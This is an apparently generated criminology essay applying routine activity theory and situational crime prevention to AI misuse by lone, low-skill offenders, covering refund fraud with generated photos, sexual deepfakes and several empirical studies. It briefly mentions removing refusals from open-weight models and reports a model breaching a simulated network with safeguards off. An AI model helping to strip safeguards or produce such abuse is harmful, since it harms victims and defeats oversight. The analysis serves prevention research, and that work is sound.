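# Threat modeling AI misuse by low-resource individual offenders

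## How routine activity theory and situational crime prevention explain a crime

Routine activity theory and situational crime prevention are related approaches in criminology. Both treat a crime as an event and look for its causes in the setting where it happened, including what was within reach, who was watching and how much effort the act took. Criminologists developed them by studying burglary, car theft and vandalism, and later applied them to online fraud and stalking. They are also relevant to AI misuse by low-resource individual offenders, who act alone, with little skill, money, time or infrastructure, and use tools anyone can get.

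In a simple example, a customer orders a lamp, which arrives intact. The customer uses an image generator to make a picture of the lamp with a cracked base, sends it to the shop, gets a refund, and keeps the lamp. This fraud required a customer willing to cheat, a refund procedure that accepts a photo as proof of damage, and the absence of any person or software to check the photo or ask for the lamp back. If any one of these had been different, the shop would probably have kept its money. The customer's character explains very little of what is new here. Ten years ago, the same person, just as dishonest, would have had to break the lamp or learn to edit photographs, and might well not have bothered.

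### Three conditions that have to coincide

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in 1979 in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*. They wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen after the Second World War while the country grew richer, which is hard to explain if poverty causes crime. They attributed the rise to changes in people's daily routines. As Horgan, Collier and colleagues recount in *Reterritorialising the policing of cybercrime in the post-COVID-19 era*, women were moving into workplaces, so more homes stood empty for longer. In a 1980 follow-up, Felson and Cohen cited a 30.6 percent rise in married women's participation in paid work and a 118 percent rise in the share of female college students in the population. Households also owned more goods that one person could carry away and sell. Burglary could therefore rise even if no more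 people were inclined to burgle.

Routine activity theory holds that a crime can happen only when a likely offender and a suitable target meet in time and space without a capable guardian. A suitable target is a person, object or procedure that an offender considers both worth attacking and possible to attack. A guardian is someone or something able to protect the target by being present, watching or intervening. The theory uses the term "target" rather than "victim" because the two can be in different places. In a burglary, the target is the television, and its owner may be miles away. Later work added handlers, who have personal influence over a potential offender, and place managers, who run the setting.

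Routine activity theory differs from its rivals in taking criminal inclination "as given", in Cohen and Felson's words (quoted in Yar, 2005, *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*). They allowed that poverty or upbringing can push people towards crime, but held that such pressures are never sufficient by themselves and that there is no shortage of people with some motive.

Sutton (2018), in *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme masquerades as a theory of crime*, calls the three conditions a truism that people can apply only after a crime has succeeded. The shop's clerk, for example, counts as a capable guardian only if the clerk spots the fake crack, so the label follows the outcome, and a failed attempt falls outside the theory. This criticism seems right about a good deal of loose writing in the field, but it is much weaker when a researcher defines guardianship beforehand and then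 counts crimes. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes a study of that kind, on vandalism in Manchester's buses. Buses with a conductor, whom anyone could have identified as a guardian in advance, suffered less damage than buses with only a driver. On the driver-only buses, the upper deck had more than twenty times as many incidents as the lower, a gap too large to be explained by differences between the passengers upstairs and downstairs.

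### Changing the setting

Situational crime prevention, the practical counterpart to routine activity theory, reduces a specific crime by changing the setting in which it happens rather than the offender's character. Ronald Clarke, its main developer, defined it in three parts, which *Situational measures and mechanisms* quotes and works through. First, the measures reduce opportunity for "highly specific forms of crime". Second, they manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. Third, they make the crime harder and riskier, or less rewarding and excusable, "as judged by a wide range of offenders".

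The chapter's example is the theft of expensive clothes by the armful. "Shop theft" would be too broad a category, because a measure against one kind of shop theft may do nothing about another. Hanging garments with the hooks facing alternate ways makes it slow to lift a whole rack at once. A thief can still steal, but gets one coat instead of ten or has to stay longer. By the same standard, "AI fraud" is too broad, whereas "refund claims for cheap household goods, supported only by a generated photo" is about the right scope.

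These explanations rest on an assumption about how offenders decide. Clarke and his co-author Derek Cornish assume only that offenders act with some purpose, take some account of effort, risk and reward, and could have done otherwise. They do not assume careful calculation, and they take no view on what people ought to want, so the reward can be thrills or revenge as well as money. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) states a stronger version, in which potential offenders rationally choose crime and the method, and need to maximise reward and minimise risk. That version sounds wrong for a jealous former partner or a bored fourteen-year-old.

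Suppose a person offends when the benefit they expect, *b*, is greater than the effort, *e*, plus the risk, *r*, as they perceive them, all on one scale. A measure that adds *c* to the effort or risk then stops everyone whose surplus, *b* − *e* − *r*, was positive but no larger than *c*, and nobody else. How much a small obstacle achieves therefore depends on how many people have a small surplus. Many low-resource individual offenders plausibly do, since a person who acts on a whim with a free app has not invested much. But this would have to be checked against evidence, and the answer may differ between a customer after twenty dollars and a stalker with a fixation.

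One of the usual starting points for evidence is a change in Britain's gas supply. Between 1958 and 1977, suppliers replaced toxic coal gas with non-toxic natural gas, and suicides in England and Wales fell substantially. Other means remained available, but many people evidently did not turn to them. Although suicide is not a crime problem, Clarke and Pat Mayhew used the case to argue that if removing one opportunity among many can change so grave a decision, it should change less serious ones too.

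The record on steering locks is more mixed. Carmakers fitted them to all new cars in England from January 1971. In the London figures, thefts of new cars fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, but thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, so the total hardly changed (917 and 918). The locks protected the cars that had them, but some thieves appear to have switched to cars without them, which criminologists call displacement. When a measure covers only some targets, whether it looks like a success can depend on whether the evaluation also counts crimes against the unprotected ones.

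Cornish and Clarke's 2003 list contains 25 techniques in five groups. An earlier list had twelve, grouped under effort, risk and reward. In 1997 Clarke changed those headings to *perceived* effort, *perceived* risks and *anticipated* rewards, because a lock deters only offenders who notice it.

The most familiar group of techniques raises the effort a crime takes. The developer of an image generator could make it refuse to sexualise a photo of a real person, so that a pupil who wants a fake nude of a classmate would have to look for another tool. Another group raises the risk, meaning the chance of detection. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American centre that publishes guidance for police, offenders say in interviews that they worry more about capture than about the punishment that follows, because being careful can reduce their chance of capture but does little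 about the punishment. If a voice-cloning service required verified accounts, investigators would have a name to start from after a threatening call.

Reducing the rewards of a crime requires knowing what they are, and the centre's list includes sexual release, excitement, revenge and respect from peers. For the pupil, the reward may well be the reaction of others in the group chat. If the messaging platform recognised the fake and removed it within minutes, much of the audience would never see it.

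Richard Wortley's work added reducing provocations to the scheme. He noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment set off violence in prisons and pubs, and argued that situational prevention had focused too exclusively on opportunity and neglected what prompts people to act. After a break-up, for example, a social network could stop showing someone their former partner's new photos, which might keep them from making a fake profile of that partner. The fifth group removes excuses. Offenders judge their own conduct morally and talk themselves out of guilt with justifications that criminologists call techniques of neutralization. A refund form could work like a customs declaration by making the customer declare "this photo shows the item as it arrived". This would not stop a determined liar, but customers could no longer excuse a false photo by telling themselves that nobody asked.

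*Understanding situational crime prevention*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, explains that the approach includes a working method as well as a list of measures to choose from. Researchers and practitioners define the problem together, try a measure, evaluate it and publish the result. Critics object that this approach leaves the root causes of crime unaddressed and prevents only the crimes that are easiest to stop. Wortley and Nick Tilley have replied that behaviour always depends partly on the immediate situation, so the situation is itself a root cause. Their answer is reasonable but incomplete, since a school that blocks one app and never talks to its pupils about consent has presumably dealt with only part of the problem.

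### Where threat modeling comes in

In computer security, the people who build or defend a system use threat modeling to plan for attacks. They write down who might attack the system, what those attackers want and can do, and where defenders could stop them. They write this down because a defence can only be judged against a stated attacker. For example, a bicycle lock that stops a passer-by won't stop someone with an angle grinder.

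Threat modeling overlaps with criminology. The attacker corresponds to the likely offender, the thing of value to the suitable target, and the defences to guardians and added effort. The security engineer's attack path corresponds to the criminologist's crime script, which sets out the steps of an offence in order. Yet Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, found that the two fields had worked largely separately. They matched passwords and firewalls to locks and fences, and forum members who report illegal posts to neighbours who overlook a courtyard. They thought the main benefit for security practitioners would be more structure in how they devise, carry out and monitor defences.

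Misuse by individuals gives a further reason to combine criminology with threat modeling. Security engineers usually look for flaws in a system, but the customer with the lamp exploited no software flaw. The image generator made an image, the upload form accepted it, and the refund procedure paid out as its designers intended. Criminology can help explain why a person with no particular skill would bother to do this, and what would discourage them. Threat modeling requires defenders to specify what an offender is able to do. This matters because a refusal built into one commercial image generator does nothing against a person who can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision. However, the new framework that Ife and colleagues propose is for disrupting malware delivery and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which are seldom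 the work of somebody acting alone with a phone.

### Whether the theory works online

Cohen and Felson's burglar has to be at the house while the residents are out. In the lamp case nobody goes anywhere, so it is unclear whether there is still a convergence.

Peter Grabosky, writing in 2001, thought online crime was largely "old wine in new bottles" and named routine activity theory among the established theories that could explain it. Yar examined this claim in 2005 and concluded that the theory's core concepts carry over to a significant degree, but that a simple, wholesale application is problematic. The problem concerns space and time, because the theory explains crime by who and what comes together, where and when. This works in a town, where the layout is fairly fixed and daily life follows a routine. A house is a certain distance from the burglar's and stands empty at certain hours.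 *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) summarises Yar's argument that neither kind of order exists online, since virtual spaces are volatile, no distances separate them, and activity in them follows no common schedule. If offenders and targets do not converge in any orderly way, the pattern that the theory was supposed to explain is missing.

Offender and victim do converge in online crimes, but in a different way. *Being Pursued Online* (Reyns, Henson and Fisher, 2011) builds on John Eck and Ronald Clarke's 2003 idea about crimes in which the two never meet face to face. In such crimes a network can serve as the meeting place, even if they use it at different times, as when a customer uploads a photo at midnight and a clerk opens it at nine. Miró-Llinares and Moneva add that this delay may even widen the opportunity, because an offender can leave something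 in place for people to come upon over months. Their example is a phishing message, a fraudulent email that asks for personal data. It has no effect until the recipient opens it, much as a thief can't steal an object until both are in the same room.

They also propose dividing "cyberspace" into many *cyber places*, such as a forum, a public timeline or a private message thread. These differ in how people can interact, how many others can see what happens, and what people mostly come to do. More people can see an insult on a public timeline than one in a private message, so more people could act as guardians. Seen this way, online settings have some of the structure that Yar found missing.

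Reyns and colleagues tested their version on cyberstalking in a sample of 974 college students. Measures of online exposure, proximity to motivated offenders, guardianship, target attractiveness and the students' own online deviance all predicted victimization. These results support the adapted theory, but only for one offence and a rather narrow population. They are evidence about which people become victims and don't settle whether a network is a "place" in the sense the theory needs, since some other explanation of why exposed people become victims could fit the same associations. Five years later, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) still judged in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* that neither theoretical analysis nor empirical studies had clearly established whether the theory suits cybercrime.

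It is still unclear how much "convergence" explains when offenders and targets meet online. In a town, most burglars are nowhere near most houses, so proximity helps explain which houses are burgled. If a network always keeps every user within reach of every other, offender and target are always converging, and other differences must explain why some cases end in a crime and others don't. Delay also makes it hard to say when a guardian was absent. Suppose a pupil makes a fake nude on Sunday, posts it on Monday, and the classmate hears of it on Thursday. A parent could have interrupted the first step, a moderator the second and a friend the third, so guardians were absent at several different times. The classmate need not have been online at all, because the offender's target was a copy of a photo already saved on a phone.

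Yar's objection is strongest for a stranger who sends the same scam to thousands of people, and much weaker for the pupil and the classmate, who share a building five days a week. Horgan and colleagues argue that the idea of an internet without territory was always exaggerated, because a good deal of online harm grows out of local relationships and concerns. They add that companies such as Facebook and Google have powers of guardianship that nobody had before the internet. If they are right, the main problem online is often that those who could act as guardians do not, rather than that no guardian could exist.

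### Earlier applications to AI-enabled crime

A few studies have already applied routine activity theory to AI. Shetty, Choi and Park (2024) applied it to AI-enabled cybercrime. *Artificial intelligence in social engineering* (Dzuba, 2025), published in the journal of the International Association for Computer Information Systems, is a content analysis of scams that work by deceiving people. Dzuba narrowed an initial 183 papers to 27, then sorted incidents by offender, target and missing guardian, and by stage, from reconnaissance to the crime itself. Dzuba concludes that AI makes these scams cheaper, more convincing and easier to scale, and that the theory in its current form does not deal with this adequately. Dzuba also raises the possibility that an AI system might count as the motivated offender.

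That last suggestion adds little for a lone offender with a consumer app, because a person still picks the target and wants the result. AI has changed the effort involved. The evidence is also too weak to support the conclusion. Much of it comes from news reports and from companies that sell security products, such as Proofpoint, Mimecast and CrowdStrike, which have an interest in alarming figures. The comparison between traditional and AI-assisted scams is qualitative and gives no rates for matched cases. Many of the prominent examples involve state-linked groups or large corporate thefts, such as the 25 million dollars that a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. These examples are also mostly frauds that succeeded, so Sutton's complaint applies again: without the failed attempts, nobody can tell from such a collection which guardians were capable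 of stopping a fraud.

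## Who counts as a low-resource individual offender, and what AI gives them

A team can use AI to cheat a company by staging a video call with deepfaked executives, and a customer can use it to cheat one by faking a crack in a lamp. Most measures that would stop the customer would do little to hinder the team. Such offenders differ in five resources: skill, money, time, accomplices and infrastructure.

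### Five resources

A low-resource individual offender acts alone, with little technical skill, money, time or infrastructure. They can follow instructions on a screen, but can't write software or edit a photo convincingly by hand. They will pay for an app or a month's subscription, and spend an evening on the offence rather than several weeks. They use a phone or a home computer with ordinary accounts, and have no servers, stolen identities or bank accounts in other people's names.

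These limits are rough. Some stalkers keep going for years, so they don't fit the time limit well. It makes more sense to count time per attempt, because a fake profile takes about an hour to set up, even if it is the stalker's fortieth.

The limits also describe what the person has without the AI tool. If a chatbot's abilities counted as its user's skill, nobody with a good chatbot would be unskilled, and the class would shrink as AI improved. Counting only the person's own abilities keeps the class the same, though the harm its members can do may grow.

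An organised group differs from a low-resource individual mainly in having accomplices and infrastructure. One member writes the messages, another runs the servers, and "money mules" pass the proceeds through their own bank accounts. If a platform closes one of the group's accounts, somebody opens another. A skilled lone hacker works without this help but can modify an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses requests.

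AI companies also plan for unskilled offenders, but they have different people in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for models that help "novice actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", again for chemical and biological weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors" in the same context. A science graduate trying to make a pathogen is a novice by these standards, but has far more training than a fourteen-year-old using a nudify tool, which is an app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude.

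The larger difference is the scale of harm. The risks OpenAI covers there include more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Twenty-five million false $40 refunds would also total a billion dollars, but each is a separate small incident.

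The companies don't claim these documents cover everything. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google has other responsibility practices alongside its framework. But a test of whether a model helps novices with weapons is no evidence about whether it will generate a fake nude image of a classmate.

### Three hard cases

A teenager who makes a fake nude with an app counts as a low-resource individual offender if no one else helps. Classmates who only laugh at the picture in a group chat are an audience. The teenager may have made it for them, but they did not help to make it. If one pupil supplies the photo, another pays for the app and a third posts the result, they are a group, although none of them has any skill.

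A person who asks a stranger on a forum to make the image doesn't count as a low-resource individual offender, at least for that step, because the skill comes from an accomplice. This matters for prevention because the stranger can refuse, ask for money or keep a record. If the same person later switches to a nudify tool, they enter the class without gaining any skill.

A lone fraudster who rents a criminal service is harder to classify as an individual offender. In *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025) describe "cybercrime as a service", in which criminals sell tools and expertise to others who lack them. They point out that this trade still depends on dealings within groups, often with leaders, technical experts and money mules. They argue that generative AI, by contrast, lets people with little knowledge of computing or foreign languages act independently.

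By that reasoning, the renter falls outside the class, even if they work alone, because other people supply labour and infrastructure. A subscription to an ordinary app is also rented infrastructure, but anyone can buy one, whereas the renter has to find criminals and trust them with money. That difference is small when the seller of an abusive tool advertises it like any other app. The tool's customers belong inside the class because they need no criminal contacts to get it.

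### What AI replaces

AI can replace skill by editing photos or writing fluent messages in a language the offender doesn't speak. It can also replace labour by drafting fifty different messages for a harasser who would have tired after five.

Suppose that a school has *N* pupils, that a share *m* of them would make a fake nude of a classmate if it were easy, and that a share *s* are able to. If willingness and ability are unrelated, the expected number of pupils who are both willing and able is

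*N* × *m* × *s*.

If 4 percent of 1,000 pupils are willing and 2 percent can edit photos well enough, the expected number who are both is 0.8. An app that anyone can use raises the able share, *s*, to nearly 1 and the expected number to about 40. These figures are invented, but they show why motive becomes scarcer than skill. Once everyone is able, a better app cannot increase the number further, so it depends on how many pupils are willing and what other obstacles they face.

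The calculation assumes that the app leaves willingness unchanged. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama supports this view, having described technology in 2011 as "merely a magnifier" of the intentions people already have. The criminologist Asher Flynn partly disagrees, arguing in *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* that the new tools, together with the acceptance of face-swapping as harmless fun, give "access and motivation to a broader range of people". If that is right, an easy tool can raise *m* as well as *s*, because some people want to try something only once they see that they can.

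### Did cybercrime rise after ChatGPT?

If AI has made many more people capable of online crime, some of the effect might show in crime reports. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for it around 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it, then measures the gap between the two at the event:

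*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × *time* + β₂ × *after* + β₃ × *time since release* + ε

*Y* is the number of reports in a week, and *after* is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the weekly trend before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards, and ε is the error.

The researchers ran this on two sets of data. The first was 464,190,074 reports from January 2022 to October 2023 on AbuseIPDB, where website administrators and security software report internet addresses that have attacked or spammed them. The second was 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023 on Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

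| Weekly reports | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the release | +14,110 a week | +4.2 a week |
| Jump at the release (95% interval) | 1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | 722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change in trend afterwards | −16,670 a week (p = 0.079) | +10.2 a week (p = 0.044) |

Just before the release, the fitted trends stood at about 4.6 million addresses and 950 scams a week, so the jumps were roughly 24 percent and 76 percent. Luu and Samuel conclude that the release of generative AI is associated with more cybercrime, but they advise caution about treating the association as causal.

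They also report that cryptocurrency scams continued to rise after the jump, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a second model, they adjusted for Bitcoin's price and for the similarity between one week's count and the next. The jump remained, at about 700 reports a week, though with a wide interval (58 to 1,342), but the change in trend was no longer statistically significant.

The main difficulty is that β₂ also includes the effect of everything else that changed at about the same time. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Many of its customers were desperate to recover their money, which made them obvious targets for scammers, and controlling for Bitcoin's price would capture only part of that effect. Reports would also have jumped if more administrators had connected their security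 software to AbuseIPDB that winter, even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

A control series would help separate these explanations. It could track an offence that a chatbot can't help with, reported through the same website. If reports of that offence also jumped, AI would be a poor explanation. Luu and Samuel mention a control series but did not include one.

The timing is also a little odd. People took up ChatGPT over many months, so any effect through unskilled users should have built up gradually. Instead, the count of malicious addresses rose abruptly and then stayed almost flat, falling by about 2,600 a week (14,110 minus 16,670). Generative AI was also already available in the earlier period, since anyone with a suitable computer could download the image generator Stable Diffusion from August 2022.

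A more basic problem for studying low-resource individual offenders is that neither database records whether an offender used AI or worked alone. AbuseIPDB's figures include both hijacked computers that scan the internet for weak passwords and novices' first phishing pages. So although the study is reasonable evidence that reports rose, it is weak evidence about who was behind the rise.

Researchers could test the claim about skill more directly by recruiting people with no experience of fraud, giving a random half of them an AI system, and asking everyone to write a phishing message. They would send the messages to volunteers who had agreed to such a test without knowing when it would come, and count how many clicked. Because the AI was assigned at random, a difference in clicks between the two groups would measure how much it helped unskilled people. Fiorinelli and Zucca base their case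 for independent novices largely on what models can write, which doesn't show how many people a novice can fool. Even a novice whose messages drew many clicks would still have to collect the money without being caught.

AI capability per dollar is rising. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The quickest attempt cost an estimated $50. The model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

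A customer using the public version would face its safeguards. How soon similar abilities reach open-weight models therefore matters for this class of offender. On cyber tasks, open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months in 2025, and the AI Security Institute has since found a narrower gap. The institute adds that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

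### What perpetrators say about their motives

If motive is the scarcer ingredient, it helps to know what the motives are. Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024 for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025). All ten perpetrators had made and shared synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent.

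Several of the ten described making almost no effort. One found a website through an ordinary search, uploaded a picture and let the site do the rest. Another said he was surprised, and rather scared, by how simple it was. These two look like low-resource individual offenders, but some of the others do not. One relied on a friend who subscribed to better video tools, and another belonged to an online community in which up to twenty people edited and passed around a woman's images.

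Curiosity was a common motive, especially among perpetrators over 35, who had grown up without such tools. One described the buzz of finding out he could make such a thing. But curiosity was seldom the only motive, since they all went on to share what they made.

Some wanted revenge, always on a partner, a former partner or someone who had turned them down. A man whom the researchers call Eugene made dating profiles of his former partner and filled them with sexual fakes. He said he was very angry at the time, but he still avoided any photo traceable to him. Even an angry offender may give some thought to risk, which is about as much rationality as Clarke and Cornish assume.

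Approval from friends came up repeatedly. One man said his friends were in awe of his fakes and asked how he made them, and that nobody told him not to send them. Another made fakes of male friends for their stag parties and enjoyed being the centre of attention. A third targeted a friend the others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay". Seven of the ten had also taken part in abuse involving real intimate images.

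Only the victims mentioned money. Four of them said that someone they had met online threatened to send fakes to their friends unless they paid. None of the ten perpetrators admitted to extortion, perhaps because professional extortionists are unlikely to volunteer for interviews.

In the earlier formula, friends' applause raises the benefit, *b*, while the app lowers the effort, *e*. The perceived risk, *r*, was probably also small, because no perpetrator had faced legal consequences. Three victims had tried to report the abuse, but the police took no action. The police advised one victim to change her phone number and another to delete the photo.

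### How they justify it

Most of the perpetrators recognized that sexual deepfakes cause harm but didn't think their own had. Flynn and colleagues explain this with techniques of neutralization, the justifications people use to reduce guilt. Gresham Sykes and David Matza listed five in 1957, and the interviews contain traces of all five.

Offenders *deny responsibility* when they blame forces outside their control, as some of these men blamed AI for making the images so easy to create. They *deny injury* when they claim nobody got hurt. One man distinguished malicious fakes that pass for real from fakes that are "clearly done as a joke", and said his own were jokes. They *deny the victim* when they claim the person deserved it or brought it on themselves. The man from the online community argued the woman had put her pictures on a subscription site herself, so they were fair game. Eugene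 thought his former partner should be punished for cheating on him.

*Condemning the condemners*, or turning the criticism on the critics, was less evident, though a few suggested that people who call this abuse are oversensitive. An *appeal to higher loyalties* puts some other commitment above the norm, and here that commitment was usually to fitting in with friends. The researchers also include a man who called his fakes of a former partner "art", though that example seems a poor fit.

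Other people make these excuses too, so offenders don't have to invent them. One victim called the fake of her "a very stupid joke that went too far". In an American survey by Brigham and colleagues (2024), the most common reason people gave for finding deepfakes acceptable was that they saw no harm in them. Until 2023, England and Wales left sexual deepfakes out of their image-abuse laws on the similar ground that a fake does less harm than a real picture.

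If a pupil tells himself "it's only a joke" before opening the app, a message contradicting that excuse might stop him. The message would have no excuse to contradict if he only thinks of it a week later, when the classmate is in tears. These interviews can't show when the excuse occurred to him, because all of them took place after the event.

The sample has other limits, most of which Flynn and colleagues acknowledge. A recruitment company invited people from its database, 33 said they were eligible, and 25 took part for a small payment. Only two of the ten perpetrators were women. The Australian parliament was debating a law against sharing such images at the time, which may have made participants careful about what they admitted. All participants were adults, and the perpetrators' average age was 37, so the study is only indirect evidence about teenagers. It can show which motives exist,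 but not how common each one is.

### How many people admit to it

Flynn and colleagues cite a survey, published by Flynn and others in 2022, of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. About 8 percent said they had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of someone, and over 14 percent said somebody had done this to them. Men and younger people were more likely to admit doing it.

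Eight percent is close to 490 people, which is a lot for an offence that supposedly required skill. The question covered any digital alteration, so the figure may include crude cut-and-paste jobs as well as convincing fakes. People also hide things from surveys, so the true figure could be higher. The survey appeared before nudify tools became easy to find, and it suggests that lack of skill held back fewer people than the school example implied, since a clumsy fake is good enough for a cruel joke. AI may contribute more by making fakes believable, and therefore more useful for threats and humiliation.

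### The objection from root causes

Cohen and Felson took criminal inclination as given, which looks like a serious omission for image abuse. Their theory of a "likely offender" and a "suitable target" doesn't account for gender, the most consistent pattern in the offence. Women suffer technology-facilitated sexual violence far more often than men, and men commit more of it. Flynn and colleagues review feminist research that traces this to unequal power between men and women, and to norms that treat women as objects.

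They add male peer support theory, which Walter DeKeseredy proposed in 1988. It holds that some men have friends who share and reinforce beliefs that make abusing women seem normal and justified. If a regulator removes an app, those friends and beliefs remain. The seven perpetrators who had also abused real images evidently did not need AI to mistreat someone. A practical worry is that if prevention treats a woman's photo as the suitable target, the easiest advice is to tell her to take it down, which makes her responsible for his offence.

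Defenders of opportunity theories can answer that misogyny is centuries older than nudify tools, so it can't by itself explain why fakes of schoolgirls multiplied within a few years. A sudden drop in the effort needed to make them can explain the increase. Misogyny may explain whom offenders target, while opportunity may explain how many of them act. In the school example, each strengthens the other's effect, so lowering either one reduces the number of offences.

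Situational crime prevention also takes more account of peer influence than the objection implies. Cornish and Clarke's list of things to change includes rewards, such as applause in a group chat, and excuses, such as "everyone does it." People who disagree about the cause can also agree on many of the measures. Flynn and colleagues, whose analysis is built on male peer culture, recommend both restrictions on the availability and advertising of deepfake tools and education that challenges gender norms.

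This answer justifies acting on opportunity now, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave motive out of the explanation. Suppose the pupils at two schools of the same size all have the same apps. At one school, friends would be disgusted by a fake nude and 1 percent of pupils are willing to make one, while at the other, friends would cheer and 8 percent are willing. The second school has eight times as many potential offenders, and the tools don't explain the difference. As the tools become easier to use, motive will account for more of the variation between places, so researchers who apply routine activity theory to AI misuse have good reason to measure motive as well.

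Misogyny does not explain every case either. Two of the men in the interviews made fakes of male friends, and Eugene's victim was a man. The researchers explain these cases with a broader idea of masculinity, in which men gain status by dominating anyone they see as weak or feminine. That fits the teasing of a friend for seeming gay, but it fits Eugene's revenge less well. Any root causes in the case of the customer with the lamp must be quite different.

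## What makes a person or a procedure a suitable target

A pupil willing to make a fake nude still has to choose a victim, and a dishonest customer has to choose a shop. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) name four properties that affect a target's risk, all judged from the offender's viewpoint: value, inertia, visibility and access (VIVA). For example, record-shop thieves take more copies of the latest hit than of a similarly priced Beethoven CD, because few of them want the Beethoven.

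### The four properties

*Value* is whatever the offender wants from the target. Someone who wants revenge on a former partner has no use for a fake of a famous stranger. AI doesn't change whom he is angry with, but a convincing fake is more useful to him as a threat than a clumsy one. In the lamp case, the value is the refund plus a lamp that still works, and AI doesn't change either.

*Inertia* originally meant weight. Thieves prefer small electronic goods to heavy ones, and Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale. A textbook chapter, KPU's *Environmental Criminology*, extends inertia to obstacles such as a target's height and strength. For a digital target, the nearest equivalent is the material and work an offender needs to turn it into something useful, since physical obstacles don't matter to someone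 editing a photo. AI has changed this property most. For instance, faking the broken lamp no longer takes editing skill.

*Visibility* is whether offenders notice the target. Strangers can see a person's face on a public profile, while people at the same school can see a classmate even without one. Offenders can learn from a shop's help page or from other customers that a photo is enough to get a refund. AI plays little part in making either the person or the procedure visible.

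*Access* is whether the offender can get to the target. For a burglar this depends on things like street layout, and for a pupil it depends on whether he can get a photo. An image generator reduces how much access an offender needs, because he can work from one photo instead of having to find twenty, but it doesn't give him access to a private account.

A person can become a more suitable target for image abuse without changing their behavior, just as televisions became easier to steal as they got lighter, even though their owners were no more careless than before.

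### From celebrities to people nobody has heard of

Older deepfake methods favoured famous targets. Face-swapping software took skill and many pictures of the target. Later, people began sharing small add-on files that let an image generator reproduce one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found more than 34,000 of these files labelled "Celebrity" on a single site, with almost 15 million downloads. Making one took as few as 20 clear photos, which are easy to find for an actor and harder to find for a colleague. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that current tools can work from a single ordinary photo, and some services charge as little as six cents an image.

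Cui and colleagues studied whether this had changed who the targets are, using a board on 4chan, a largely anonymous forum with weak moderation, where users post a photo and ask strangers to make a sexual image from it. They collected 3,661 threads from 41 days in early 2026, containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 images and videos. Software narrowed the images to sexual ones, then to those AI had generated, and finally to real photos in which AI had replaced only the clothing, which left 15,902. The researchers also checked 200 of the videos by hand and found that over 98 percent were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203. The total was 24,105 items, or nearly 590 a day.

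A classifier built on Google's Gemini model then sorted the items by whether they showed a celebrity, a category that included any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Non-celebrities accounted for 55.8 percent of the items. Their share was higher for videos (60.3 percent) than for images (53.5 percent), perhaps because a video model can animate any single photo, while many of the add-on files for images are still made for particular celebrities. About 75 percent of the 16,876 requests on the board were for non-celebrities.

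Ordinary people make up a large part of the total, even allowing for the classifier's errors. It was right on 88 of 100 test images, so their true share could be anywhere from about 44 percent, if all its mistakes were celebrities it had failed to recognise, to about 68 percent, if they were all ordinary people it had mistaken for celebrities.

Cui and colleagues go further and conclude that users mostly target people in their own social circles. Some threads support this. A few image makers accepted only targets the requester knew in real life, and others asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. But the classifier only separates famous people from everyone else, so it puts a stranger with 3,000 followers in the same category as a former girlfriend.

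### Who makes the images

The researchers also describe a small core of 61 producers who posted under a name and had each posted at least five items. Together they made 4,981 of the items. One of them made 780, and the top ten made about two-thirds of the 4,981. These producers seem to attract requests, since they started all five of the busiest threads. Seventeen of them also taught others how to make such images. Some apparently wanted recognition, while others used their free work to advertise paid commissions.

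Cui and colleagues write that the ecosystem "runs on" this cohort, but their figures don support so strong a claim. The cohort's 61 members made 21 percent of the items. Anonymous or occasional posters made the rest, and nobody can tell whether there were dozens of them or thousands.

The people who requested images relied on an accomplice's skill, so they were not low-resource individual offenders for that step. Their requests are still useful evidence about whom people want to target when no site rule limits the choice. The researchers could match only 23 percent of requests to a response, although their face-matching software probably missed some.

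### How much of the shift is real

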